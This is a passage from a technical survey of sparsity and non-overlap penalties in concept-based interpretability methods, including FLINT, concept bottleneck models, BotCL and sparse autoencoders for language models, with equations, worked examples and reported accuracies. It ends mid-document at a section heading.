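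The last two rows show that entropy can be a poor measure of sparsity. Softmax depends only on the differences between activations, so (5, 1, 1, 1) has the same entropy as (4, 0, 0, 0) even though it has four active concepts. The entropy of (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which has one weakly active concept, is almost as high as that of four equal activations, so training can reduce the entropy by enlarging activations instead of reducing the number of active concepts. An L1 term counteracts both effects.

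Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, combined the two penalties in a system called FLINT, which trains two models together. The predictor is an ordinary deep classifier. The interpreter takes the outputs of some of the predictor's later layers, computes a vector $\Phi(x)$ of non-negative concept activations, and predicts the class from a weighted sum of them. One loss term rewards agreement between the two models and another rewards rebuilding the input from the activations. The sparsity terms are

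$$L_{cd} = -\mathcal{E}(\bar\Phi) + \sum_x \mathcal{E}(\Phi(x)) + \eta \sum_x \lVert \Phi(x) \rVert_1,$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average of the activations over a batch of training examples and $\eta$ sets the strength of the L1 term.

Low entropy for each input keeps its explanation short, and high entropy for the average code spreads activations over many concepts across the inputs. Suppose four images all have the code (4, 0, 0, 0). Their average is the same code, with an entropy of 0.26. If each image activates a different concept instead, the individual entropies do not change, but the average becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), with an entropy of 1.39, so the loss is about 1.1 lower.

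Parekh and colleagues also meant the batch term to stop concepts from becoming copies of the class scores. It cannot do so alone, since one concept per class would satisfy it perfectly if the four images came from four classes. In their experiments, concepts did become copies when the interpreter used the last block of a ResNet. Only one concept was active for any image, and each concept belonged to a single class. Putting too much weight on agreement between the models had the same effect. They addressed this by using earlier layers and tuning the weights by hand.

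Applying all the terms from the start often made training fail, so Parekh and colleagues introduced them in stages:

1. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), the loss contains only the classification and reconstruction terms.
2. The third epoch adds the agreement between predictor and interpreter.
3. From the fourth epoch on, the loss also includes the entropy and L1 terms.

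They tested the entropy terms on QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches, with ten classes and 24 concepts. A concept counted as part of an explanation if its contribution exceeded a set fraction of the largest one. At various strengths of L1, adding the entropy terms shortened the average explanation by close to one concept, while the interpreter's agreement with the predictor fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The gain is small and was shown on only one dataset.

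The extra terms barely reduced the accuracy of FLINT's predictor, which reached 84.5% on CIFAR10 and 71.0% on CUB, against 84.7% and 71.3% for the same network without them. In a survey about QuickDraw, 20 people agreed with 77.5% of the correct descriptions of concepts and rejected 83.7% of the deliberately wrong ones. FLINT's weakness is that the predictor and the interpreter are separate models and can disagree. On CUB they chose the same species for only 80.0% of the photographs, so for a fifth of them the explanation was for a different answer from the predictor's. Parekh and colleagues note that the interpreter could be used as the classifier. The bottleneck models of 2024 to 2026 discussed below also predict through their concepts.

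### How sparsity alone can switch everything off

In FLINT, the classification and reconstruction losses stop the sparsity terms from shutting down every concept. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, had neither of those losses and needed other safeguards. Their method searches a trained image network for directions that correspond to concepts, without using labels. The network has a feature vector $x_p$ for each position $p$ in the image, and each concept detector $i$ responds with a number between 0 and 1:

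$$y_{p,i} = \sigma\big((w_i^\top x_p - b_i)/M_i\big).$$

The vector $w_i$ is the concept's direction, $b_i$ is a threshold and $M_i$ sets the width of the transition from "absent" to "present". An image patch that shows a car does not usually also show a sofa or a dog, so only a few detectors should respond at any one position. The sparsity loss is therefore the entropy of the relative responses $q_{p,i} = y_{p,i} / \sum_j y_{p,j}$.

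Dividing the responses by their total removes information about their overall strength. With three detectors, responses of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.08, 0.01, 0.01) have the same proportions and entropy, 0.92 bits. In the second case no detector exceeds 0.5, so the position has no concept. If this happened at every position, the sparsity loss could be very low even though the detectors were useless. FLINT's softmax, by contrast, changes when the activations are scaled but not when a constant is added to all of them.

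Doumanoglou and colleagues added three losses:

- The maximum activation loss, $-\sum_i q_{p,i} \log_2 y_{p,i}$, requires the leading detector to respond strongly in absolute terms. It is 0.92 for the stronger responses above and 4.24 for the weaker ones.
- The inactive classifier loss requires every detector to respond to some minimum share $\nu_i$ of all positions. Otherwise one detector could claim every position and the rest could stay off. The loss for a detector is $\max(0, \nu_i - m_i)/\nu_i$, where $m_i$ is its average response after a sharpening step that discounts hesitant responses. A detector that never responds has a loss of 1.
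- The maximum margin loss, $1/M$, with $M$ shared by all detectors, favours a wide gap between the positions where a concept is present and those where it is absent.

The method also keeps the directions at right angles to one another. The directions it found were more interpretable than the network's own units when measured against images with labelled objects, parts and colours.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does a similar job with L1. It finds concepts in a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a larger learned set. Switching off every direction would increase the autoencoder's reconstruction loss. Individual directions still often end up inactive, and the method removes these after training instead of penalising them. The autoencoder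 can also have up to four times as many directions as the layer has units, whereas directions at right angles to each other can never outnumber the units.

### Sparse final layers

Many recent models leave the activations dense and make the final layer sparse, so that each class depends on few concepts. The usual penalty on the matrix of weights $W$ is the elastic net,

$$R_\alpha(W) = (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac12 \lVert W \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert_1,$$

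with $\alpha = 0.99$, which makes it almost pure L1. A solver called GLM-SAGA fits a series of such layers under different penalty strengths. As *Take 5* (2023) describes, it sets weights below a threshold to exactly zero after each step. *Show and Tell* (2025) uses the same penalty and solver, so the recipe is still current.

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied it to concepts the language model GPT-3 suggested for each class. They chose the penalty so that each class had 25 to 35 nonzero weights, roughly the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues had found for people. On ImageNet, their model had 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB, it had 211 concepts and reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7%.

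Accuracies at different levels of sparsity are hard to compare. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, therefore proposed reporting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. They recommend comparing models at NEC = 5, a number of concepts that a user can easily inspect.

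Displaying only the five largest of thirty concepts is not a substitute for training with five. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, the label-free model's predictions changed for 49.2% of the photographs, compared with 0.12% for their own model, which they had trained to an NEC of 5.

The measure also has a theoretical motive. Srivastava and colleagues prove that if a layer has as many random "concepts" as the network has features, a dense linear rule on top can reproduce any linear classifier of those features. High accuracy is then not evidence that the concepts mean anything. A low NEC weakens this effect but does not remove it. At NEC = 5, random concepts reached only 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet. On CUB they reached 68.9%, well above the label-free model's 53.5%, probably because the underlying network had already learned to separate the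 species.

De Santis and colleagues also point out that with three classes, a model with NEC = 5 can use at most 15 concepts in total, even if the images within a class vary a great deal. They count concepts per decision instead. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose absolute contributions add up to at least a fraction $\tau$ of the total, averaged over images and classes. In the goldfinch table, the absolute contributions are 6.0, 2.5 and 0.5, which total 9.0. The two largest add up to 8.5, which is enough for $\tau = 0.9$. For $\tau = 0.95$, the value they used, the target is 8.55, so all three are needed.

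The following accuracies are for the same types of network, a ResNet-18 on CUB and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Model | Sparsity | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | None | 76.7% | 76.1% |
| Label-free model (2023) | 25–35 weights per class | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Label-free model (2023) | NEC = 5 | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM (2024) | NEC = 5 | 75.8% | 73.2% |
| Model of De Santis and colleagues (2026) | NCC = 5 | 73.7% | 72.2% |

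VLG-CBM's lead is misleading. An object detector produced its training labels, looking for each concept only in images of the classes assigned that concept, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the class. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words and still nearly matched the original network's accuracy on CUB, using about 1.5 concepts per decision. When they had the detector check every image for every concept, VLG-CBM's accuracy at NCC = 5 fell to 69.1%.

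*Q-SENN* limits the concept set to 50 and the number of concepts per class to five on average. Every weight is $+\alpha$, 0 or $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a single number for the whole model. To obtain these weights, the method starts from a layer fitted by GLM-SAGA, keeps the required number of weights that are largest in magnitude, sets the rest to zero and replaces the remaining magnitudes with their average. For example, if the layer's weights were 3.0, 2.5, −5.0 and 0.1 and the target were three nonzero weights, the result would be 3.5, 3.5, −3.5 and 0. Training then holds this layer fixed and adjusts the rest of the network, and the two steps alternate several times.

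If two species both have a weight of $+\alpha$ for a concept, a higher activation raises both scores equally, so the concept cannot help tell them apart. It has to be something the species share, and other concepts must distinguish them. With the restriction on weights, 80.4% of the concepts on CUB had activations that fell into two clear groups, like "present" and "absent", compared with 53.2% without it.

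Adjusting the network to the sparse layer greatly improves accuracy. With a ResNet-50, fitting a layer of five weights per class to an unchanged network gave 77.7% on CUB and 58.0% on ImageNet. *Q-SENN*, which adjusts the network, reached 85.9% and 74.3%, close to the original networks' 86.7% and 76.1%. On ImageNet it is about two percentage points more accurate than the 2026 model of De Santis and colleagues, which used the same type of network without adjusting it and had 2,648 concepts. Unlike that model's concepts, *Q-SENN*'s 50 have no names until someone compares them with labelled attributes or text descriptions, and its designers did not test them on people.

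## Non-overlap penalties: making concepts differ from one another

An L1 penalty doesn't prevent a short explanation from listing the same property twice. Two identical concepts for golden feathers with activations of 1.0 each incur the same L1 penalty as one with an activation of 2.0 and, with equal weights, contribute the same amount to the score. An L0 penalty would remove an exact copy, but two near-copies can both remain if their activations differ on a few photographs. Many methods therefore add a term that compares the concepts with one another. These terms differ in what they compare, so two concepts that are far apart by one measure can be almost identical by another.

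### Three kinds of overlap

Two concepts overlap in direction if their vectors point the same way in the network's activation space. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. Two concepts overlap in activation if the same inputs activate both, which can be measured by the cosine or correlation between their activations across the training images. Two concepts overlap in region if their heatmaps cover the same part of the image.

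Suppose that a concept's activation is the dot product of its vector $c_i$ with a layer's features. If the matrix $Z$ holds the features of one image in each row, the list of activations is $Zc_i$, and

$$(Zc_i)\cdot(Zc_j) = c_i^\top (Z^\top Z)\, c_j.$$

This is proportional to $c_i \cdot c_j$ for every pair of concepts only if $Z^\top Z$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which requires the layer's features to be equally strong and unrelated to one another across the images. Real features rarely meet this condition, so vectors at right angles can have nearly the same activations, for example when each picks out a different feature and the two features always occur together. Overlap in region is separate from both the angle between vectors and the similarity of their activations. Concepts for "red" and "smooth" may both cover the goldfinch's forehead, while two copies of a feather detector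 may cover different wings.

Three methods illustrate the main options. Qi and colleagues' explanation network penalises overlap in activation. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) penalises overlap in direction. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures overlap in region indirectly, by comparing the image features inside the regions the concepts cover.

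| Method | What the loss compares | Measure | Lowest for two concepts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Lists of activations over the training images | Squared cosine | They are at right angles |
| Yeh and colleagues | Concept vectors | Dot product | They are opposite |
| Wang and colleagues | Average features in the covered regions | Cosine | They are opposite |

FLINT's entropy term, by contrast, spreads activations over many concepts without comparing any two of them.

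### An explanation network with a pull-away term

Qi, Khorram and Li explain one class score at a time. Their network takes the features $z$ of one layer of a trained classifier, compresses them into $n$ concept activations and predicts the classifier's score $F(x)$ from a weighted sum. Apart from standard penalties on large network weights, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(w^\top h(z^{(m)}) - F(x^{(m)})\big)^2 \;+\; \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\log(1 + q\,Q_k) \;+\; \frac{\eta}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}\right)^2.$$

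Here $M$ is the number of training images, $S$ is the number of features in the layer, and $h_i$ in the last term is the list of concept $i$'s activations over all training images.

The first term is the imitation loss, which measures how far the weighted sum is from the classifier's score. The second rewards reconstruction. A decoder is trained to rebuild the layer's features from the concepts, and $Q_k$ is its mean squared error on feature $k$. The logarithm favors rebuilding some features well and others poorly. With $q = 1$ and two features, errors of 2 and 2 give a penalty of $2\ln 3 \approx 2.20$ before averaging, while errors of 0 and 4 give only $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, although the total error is the same. Qi and colleagues wanted this because rebuilding the whole layer would fill the few available concepts with information irrelevant to the class, such as the background. They call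 the model a sparse reconstruction autoencoder, but "sparse" refers to the features it rebuilds, and no term in the loss makes the activations sparse.

The last term, the pull-away term, comes from work on generative adversarial networks (image generators trained against a second network). It is 1 if all concepts have proportional activations and 0 if every pair of activation lists is at right angles. Because it uses raw activations rather than deviations from the mean, it also penalises some unrelated concepts. If two concepts occur independently, each with an activation of 1 in a share $p$ of the images and 0 in the rest, their expected cosine is $p^2/p = p$. Two unrelated properties that each appear in half of the images therefore have a cosine of 0.5, although their correlation is zero.

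On CUB, Qi and colleagues trained one explanation network for each of the 200 species, using 50 photographs of the species and 8,000 of other birds. Each network had five concepts. More concepts did not improve the results, and some of the additional ones received a weight of zero. The comparison methods each lacked some part of the loss:

| Method | Test predictions preserved | Overlap of heatmaps (0 is ideal) |
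|---|---|---|
| Full explanation network | 99.99% | 0.66 |
| Plain network (imitation only) | 100.0% | 0.98 |
| Imitation and full reconstruction | 99.98% | 0.88 |
| Pure autoencoder (full reconstruction only) | 69.28% | 0.63 |
| Lasso (selects single features of the layer) | 71.53% | 1.21 |

The overlap score is $\lVert P\rVert_F - \sqrt{n}$, where $P$ is the matrix of correlations between the $n$ heatmaps and $\lVert P\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With five heatmaps, a score of 0.66 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.41 between two heatmaps, and 0.98 to about 0.52, so the improvement is moderate.

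The pure autoencoder's concepts overlapped least, yet they preserved the predicted species in only 69% of cases. Distinct concepts are easy to obtain if they do not have to account for the prediction. The low overlap also shows that reconstruction can separate concepts by itself, since duplicates waste capacity that the decoder needs. The full network differs from its nearest competitor in both the pull-away term and the selective reconstruction, so the table does not show how much the pull-away term contributed. Moreover, the score measures overlap in region rather than the overlap in activation that the loss penalises.

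A second experiment tested whether the five heatmaps together covered the information needed for classification. For 30 species, Qi and colleagues removed everything outside the highlighted areas, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm and ran the classifier again. It was right for 84.3% of these images, compared with 88.0% of the originals and 67.4% of images altered in the same way using a single heatmap of the class score. This result fits the claim that the concepts capture several useful parts, although five heatmaps may also leave more of the bird visible than one.

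Each concept still covered about 7 of the bird's 15 labelled parts on average. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the same research group, points out that six of those parts are crowded into the head, where a blurred heatmap easily covers several. It also reports that the explanations raised non-experts' accuracy from 56% to 72% in telling apart five similar types of seagull. On four categories of breast cancer cells, people without help soon did almost as well as the network, and the explanations brought no improvement.

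The retrospective also describes a failure that the pull-away term cannot prevent. Suppose a species has six photographs, three showing feature A and three showing feature B, and either feature is enough to identify it. Two separate concepts would have the activations (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), with no overlap. A single concept meaning "A or B" would have (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). It predicts the species just as well, duplicates nothing and leaves a concept free for other uses. This happened with downy woodpeckers. Only the males have a red patch on the head, and one concept focused on that patch in males and on a different area in females. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, such mergers were common in the group's experiments. A loss that penalized them would have to measure whether each concept means one thing to a person, and the group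 knew of no reliable way to do that automatically.

### Completeness, and a penalty on directions

Yeh and colleagues first ask whether a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a classifier. Their completeness score compares the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone ($A_C$) with the accuracy of the original network ($A_F$) and that of random guessing ($A_0$).

$$\eta = \frac{A_C - A_0}{A_F - A_0}.$$

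To estimate $A_C$, the method divides the image into overlapping patches and takes the dot product of each patch's features with each concept vector. It sets products below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest. A small trained network with 500 hidden units maps the results back to the layer's features, and the remaining layers of the original network make the prediction. A score of 1 means the concepts support the same accuracy as the full layer, and 0 means the accuracy is no better than guessing.

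Completeness is a score for the whole set of concepts. Suppose that $m$ concepts are each present with probability one half, independently of one another, and that the classifier computes their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are present. Knowing all but one of the concepts doesn't help to predict the output, so $m - 1$ concepts have a completeness of 0, while all $m$ have a completeness of 1. A method that ranks concepts by their individual effects on the output could miss every one of them. To divide the score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues average how much each concept adds to every possible subset of the others, as SHAP does for input features. In the XOR example, each concept receives $1/m$.

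High completeness does not guarantee that the concepts reproduce the network's individual predictions. Kůr and colleagues note that the score is based on accuracy against the true labels, so it can equal 1 even when predictions made from the concepts contain different mistakes from the network's. They instead propose measuring how well the concepts can recover the network's own outputs.

Completeness also does not discourage duplicates, because adding a copy of a concept never lowers the score. Yeh and colleagues therefore maximise the log-probability of the correct answer plus the regulariser

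$$R = \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{p\in T_k}\phi(p)\cdot c_k \;-\; \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq k} c_j\cdot c_k.$$

All concept vectors have length 1. $T_k$ is the set of the $K$ training patches closest to concept $k$, and $\phi(p)$ is the feature vector of patch $p$. The first part rewards closeness between a concept and its nearest patches, so that the patches a person later sees resemble one another. The second part subtracts the mean dot product between different concepts.

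Whether such a penalty squares the dot product makes a large difference. For unit vectors,

$$\sum_{j\neq k} c_j\cdot c_k = \Big\lVert \sum_k c_k \Big\rVert^2 - m,$$

so the unsquared penalty is lowest whenever the vectors add up to zero. Two copies of one vector and two copies of its opposite meet this condition, and four vectors at right angles do not:

| Four unit vectors | Mean dot product | Mean squared dot product |
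|---|---|---|
| Four identical vectors | 1 | 1 |
| $c,\ c,\ -c,\ -c$ | −0.33 | 1 |
| Four vectors at right angles | 0 | 0 |

The reward for closeness to real patches limits this problem. In many layers the features are never negative, so no two patches are more than 90 degrees apart, and concept vectors that stay near them can hardly point in opposite directions. But even then, a few duplicates add little to the penalty. A pair with a dot product of 1 and a pair with 0 receive the same total penalty as two pairs with 0.5. If the dot products were squared, the total for the first two pairs would be twice that for the other two.

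Yeh and colleagues still found duplicates when they trained 70 concepts on Animals with Attributes. They removed one of any two concepts whose dot product exceeded 0.95, which left 53. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) trained 100 concepts on the same images with the same regulariser. In two examples they give, only 44 and 53 concepts remained after they removed duplicates. They then kept the regulariser and added terms that require the concepts to rebuild the layer's features and to reproduce the scores of a separate detector of unfamiliar images. With these terms, 78 concepts remained. When they also required the concepts to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, all 100 remained. Since the penalty on dot products was the same throughout, the added requirements probably did more to keep the concepts distinct.

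The strongest evidence for Yeh and colleagues' method comes from artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours. Only five of the shapes determined the labels. Each method tested found five concepts. For each concept, graduate students looked at the ten nearest image patches and chose the shape that the patches had in common. Each of the 20 students judged two methods, so eight people judged each method.

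| Method | Correct shapes found, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 |
| Principal component analysis (directions of greatest variation) | 3.9 |
| k-means (clusters of similar patches) | 3.75 |
| ACE (clusters of patches, ranked by importance for a class) | 3.0 |

ACE returned the same shape for more than one concept, one principal component showed two shapes in all ten patches, and k-means found shapes that had no effect on the labels. Only the first of these errors is a failure of non-overlap. The study also made the task easy, because the number of concepts matched the number of relevant shapes and each shape appeared independently of the others, so nothing in the images would make two concepts have similar activations.

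In text, concepts can have separate vectors and still be close in meaning. Yeh and colleagues explained a classifier of film reviews with four concepts, two negative and two positive, at a completeness of 0.97. One of the negative concepts covered open condemnation ("awful", "waste"), and the other milder signs such as "not" and "even". When they appended phrases typical of the first negative concept to test reviews, the average score for a positive review fell from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364.

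### BotCL: consistent, distinct and nearly binary concepts

BotCL, the model of Wang and colleagues, learns its concepts together with the classifier. For each concept $i$, an attention mechanism marks the positions in the image where the concept appears. The activation $t_i$ is the total attention, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The attention also combines the image features at these positions into one vector $v_i$. Each class score is a weighted sum of the activations alone.

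Besides the classification loss, training uses three penalties on the concepts:

- The consistency loss rewards similarity, measured by the cosine, between the vectors $v_i$ of different images in which concept $i$ is active. If one photograph's "hooked bill" region contains a bill and another's contains a foot, the loss is high.
- The distinctiveness loss is the mean cosine between the average vectors $\bar v_i$ and $\bar v_j$ of different concepts. It rises if two concepts cover the same region, or different regions that look alike to the network.
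- The quantisation loss, the mean of $(|2t_i - 1| - 1)^2$, pushes each activation towards 0 or 1. It is 1 for an activation of 0.5 and 0.04 for an activation of 0.9.

The fourth term is a contrastive loss, which replaces SENN's reconstruction loss on natural photographs. It makes concept activations similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. Wang and colleagues use it because they doubt that a list of concepts can contain enough information to rebuild a photograph, in which objects can appear anywhere. They also tried reconstruction on handwritten digits, where strokes have fairly fixed positions. The default weights are 0.1 for the contrastive or reconstruction loss, 0.01 for consistency, 0.05 for distinctiveness and 0.1 for quantisation.

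With 50 concepts for the photographs and 20 for the digits, the accuracies were as follows:

| Model | CUB | ImageNet, first 200 classes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% |
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% |
| ProtoPNet (compares image patches with learned prototypes) | 72.5% | 75.2% | 98.1% |
| BotCL with reconstruction | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |
| BotCL with contrastive loss | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% |

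BotCL was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on photographs. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of classes, they found that its accuracy remained competitive up to about 200 classes but fell behind the ordinary network's beyond that. Training also tended to fail with too many concepts, so the number of concepts needs tuning for each dataset.

Their ablations, which changed one setting at a time, indicate that the non-overlap term had little effect on accuracy. On CUB and ImageNet, changing the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness losses barely changed accuracy, though it dropped slightly on CUB when the weights were zero. Large weights made training fail. Raising the quantisation weight lowered accuracy because it removed additional information from the activations, such as the size of the area a concept covers. The contrastive loss improved accuracy considerably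 on CUB. Because it uses the class labels, it may also encourage the concepts to form a code for the class, which need not consist of properties people would recognise.

Accuracy is thus a poor test of a non-overlap penalty, and Wang and colleagues had no standard for judging the concepts themselves on CUB or ImageNet. They therefore tested the concepts on artificial images like those of Yeh and colleagues. With 15 concepts, BotCL scored 0.452 for distinctiveness, a measure of how differently the concepts cover the shapes, against 0.272 for k-means. But it scored lower on purity, the degree to which each concept covers a single shape, with 0.744 against 0.978, and several of its concepts covered more than one shape. As with the woodpecker, two concepts can differ from each other while each mixes several things.

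Wang and colleagues also showed highlighted regions to online workers, 30 per concept for CUB, and asked them to choose phrases describing what the regions had in common. The workers found something in common in 87% of cases for BotCL, compared with 95% for regions the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. The results for non-overlap were weaker. The similarity between descriptions of different concepts, where lower is better, was 0.512 for the hand-marked regions, 0.549 for BotCL and 0.574 for the scribbles, so BotCL's bird concepts scored closer to the scribbles than to the hand-marked regions. On MNIST the figures were 0.071, 0.199 and 0.438, so the digit concepts were much easier to tell apart.

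### Concepts that really do occur together

All these penalties assume that good concepts are unrelated, and many real properties are not. Take four photographs. Golden feathers are visible in the first three and a red forehead in the first two, so the correct activations are $a = (1, 1, 1, 0)$ and $r = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{a\cdot r}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.82.$$

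The pull-away term for this pair is the square of their cosine similarity, 0.82² = 0.67, where exact duplicates score 1. Both concepts are correct, and a birdwatcher can clearly tell them apart, but the loss treats them as near-duplicates. Subtracting the means first, as a correlation does, lowers the similarity from 0.82 to 0.58 but doesn't remove the problem.

The model can avoid the penalty by learning worse concepts. Suppose it replaces golden feathers with "golden feathers but no red forehead", which has the activations $a - r = (0, 0, 1, 0)$. The overlap with the red forehead is now zero. Predictions don't change, because the goldfinch score $3a + 2.5r$ equals $3(a - r) + 5.5r$. The replacement also lowers the sparsity penalty, since the sum of the activations over the four photographs falls from 5 to 3. Accuracy, sparsity and non-overlap together therefore favour an explanation that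 lists only "red forehead" for a bird that also has golden feathers, and includes the feathers only when the forehead is hidden.

This account would fit C-SENN, Sawada and Nakamura's driving model, whose concepts correlated only weakly with one another and with the human labels. Objects in street scenes tend to occur together, so uncorrelated concepts could hardly match them one for one. The weak correlation with the labels could also have other causes, since the model had no access to them.

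One response is to separate the concepts' directions and leave their activations free to coincide. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) applies this to concept vectors that researchers derive from labelled examples, as TCAV does. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, vectors trained separately for "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" turned out very similar, because the three properties often appear in the same pictures. Here the overlap is at least partly an error, as a vector for smiling that also responds to cheekbones would mislead anyone who used it to test what a classifier relies on. The proposed loss is

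$$L_{\text{orth}} = \lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2,$$

where each row of $C$ is a concept vector and $I$ is the identity matrix. For unit vectors, this is the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts. It resembles the pull-away term but applies to directions.

A second loss ties each vector to its labelled examples, and a weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the non-overlap penalty relative to that loss. At $\alpha = 0$ the vectors stay entangled. If $\alpha$ grows without limit, training will most likely produce random orthogonal directions that no longer represent their concepts. The method therefore relies on labels to keep the "smiling" vector pointing to smiles while the penalty removes its overlap with the cheekbones vector, which isn't possible for concepts learned without labels.

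Another reply is that the penalty does little harm in practice. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) presents a concept orthogonality loss that assumes all concepts should be at right angles, though it concedes that partial orthogonality might suit some applications better. As a worst case, the paper duplicates 10%, 25%, 50% and then all of the concepts, and neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy changes.

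This is reassuring for models with concept labels, but it does not answer the objection for unlabelled ones. In a labelled model, each concept unit must match its label whatever the penalty does, so a duplicate can learn the same label again. The paper's conjecture about the mechanism is also compatible with the problem. It suggests that the loss may produce a large set of sparse internal features, each standing for a combination of concepts, which the last layer adds together to reconstruct the individual concepts. In the goldfinch example, such features could be "golden with red" and "golden without red", which sum to golden feathers. A labelled model displays this sum, whereas a model without labels would display the combinations.

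Some methods replace the penalty with a strict constraint. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) analyses CLIP, whose image and text features share one space. It looks for pairs of projections, one for images and one for texts, that agree as closely as possible across matching pictures and captions. Different image projections must be uncorrelated over the data, and so must different text projections. Concept whitening imposes a similar condition on a layer of a classifier. *SCoCCA* computes the concept vectors from the image projections $U$ as $C = \Sigma U$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the image features, and uses an L1 penalty to describe each new image as a sparse sum of these vectors.

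The constraint removes only one kind of overlap. Uncorrelated projections satisfy $u_i^\top \Sigma u_j = 0$, but the dot product of two concept vectors is $u_i^\top \Sigma^2 u_j$, which need not be zero. The sparse activations in the final description can also be correlated, because the constraint does not apply to them. The objection also matters less for this data. Gordon and colleagues match each concept to an ImageNet category such as "beagle", and since every ImageNet photograph has a single category label, the intended concepts hardly ever occur together. Attributes of birds or faces would be a harder test because they often do.

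How strongly to separate concepts is still a matter of tuning, and an experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests what can happen when the separation is too strong. They wanted concepts that explain why a detector accepts some images as familiar and rejects others. One term in their loss rewards separation between the concept activations of accepted and rejected images. Because this term separates groups of images rather than concepts, the result bears on non-overlap penalties only by analogy. But in both cases, a term that rewards distance can pull the concept vectors away from the patches that give them meaning.

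When Choi and colleagues gave this term a large weight, the groups moved further apart, but detection completeness (the completeness score applied to the detector) and coherence (the average closeness between a concept and its nearest patches) both declined. At a weight of 75, coherence fell to 0.768. Because they illustrate a concept only with patches whose closeness is above 0.8, few examples remained, and users could hardly have worked out what the concepts meant.

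A moderate separation weight did not always reduce detection completeness. Choi and colleagues kept the reconstruction terms, raised the separation weight from 0 to 50, and tested five detectors on photographs of places. Detection completeness fell from 0.965 to 0.943 for one detector and rose for the other four, for example from 0.947 to 0.960.

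## Sparsity and orthogonality in sparse autoencoders for language models

The concept sets described so far contain at most a few thousand concepts. Sparse autoencoders for language models often have 65,536 concepts. This is many times the number of dimensions in the layer they describe, so their concept vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Their sparsity terms also create overlap, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 add a second penalty to try to undo it.

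### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that most of the studies below use, the list has 2,304 numbers. As in the image model of De Santis and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder rewrites this list $x$ at one layer as a sum of a few learned concept vectors. (The literature calls these concepts "features" or "latents".) Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, set out the calculation, which has four steps:

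1. The encoder computes a score for every concept, $W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$.
2. A sparsity step sets most scores to zero and leaves the activations $h_i$. Older versions remove the negative scores and put an L1 penalty on the rest. Newer ones keep only the $k$ highest scores. A variant called BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more active concepts than others.
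3. The decoder rebuilds the list as $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i h_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the vector of concept $i$.
4. Training reduces $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$, without the second term if step 2 already limits the number of active concepts.

This loss rewards fidelity and sparsity. It has no term for distinctness or meaning.

The large number of concepts is based on the superposition hypothesis, that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works only if few concepts are active at once. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ in size. If 70 concepts are active at strength 1, the other 69 disturb a reading of any one of them by about $0.02\sqrt{69} \approx 0.17$. If all 65,536 were active, the disturbance would be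 about 5, too large to read a concept of strength 1.

### The limit on orthogonality

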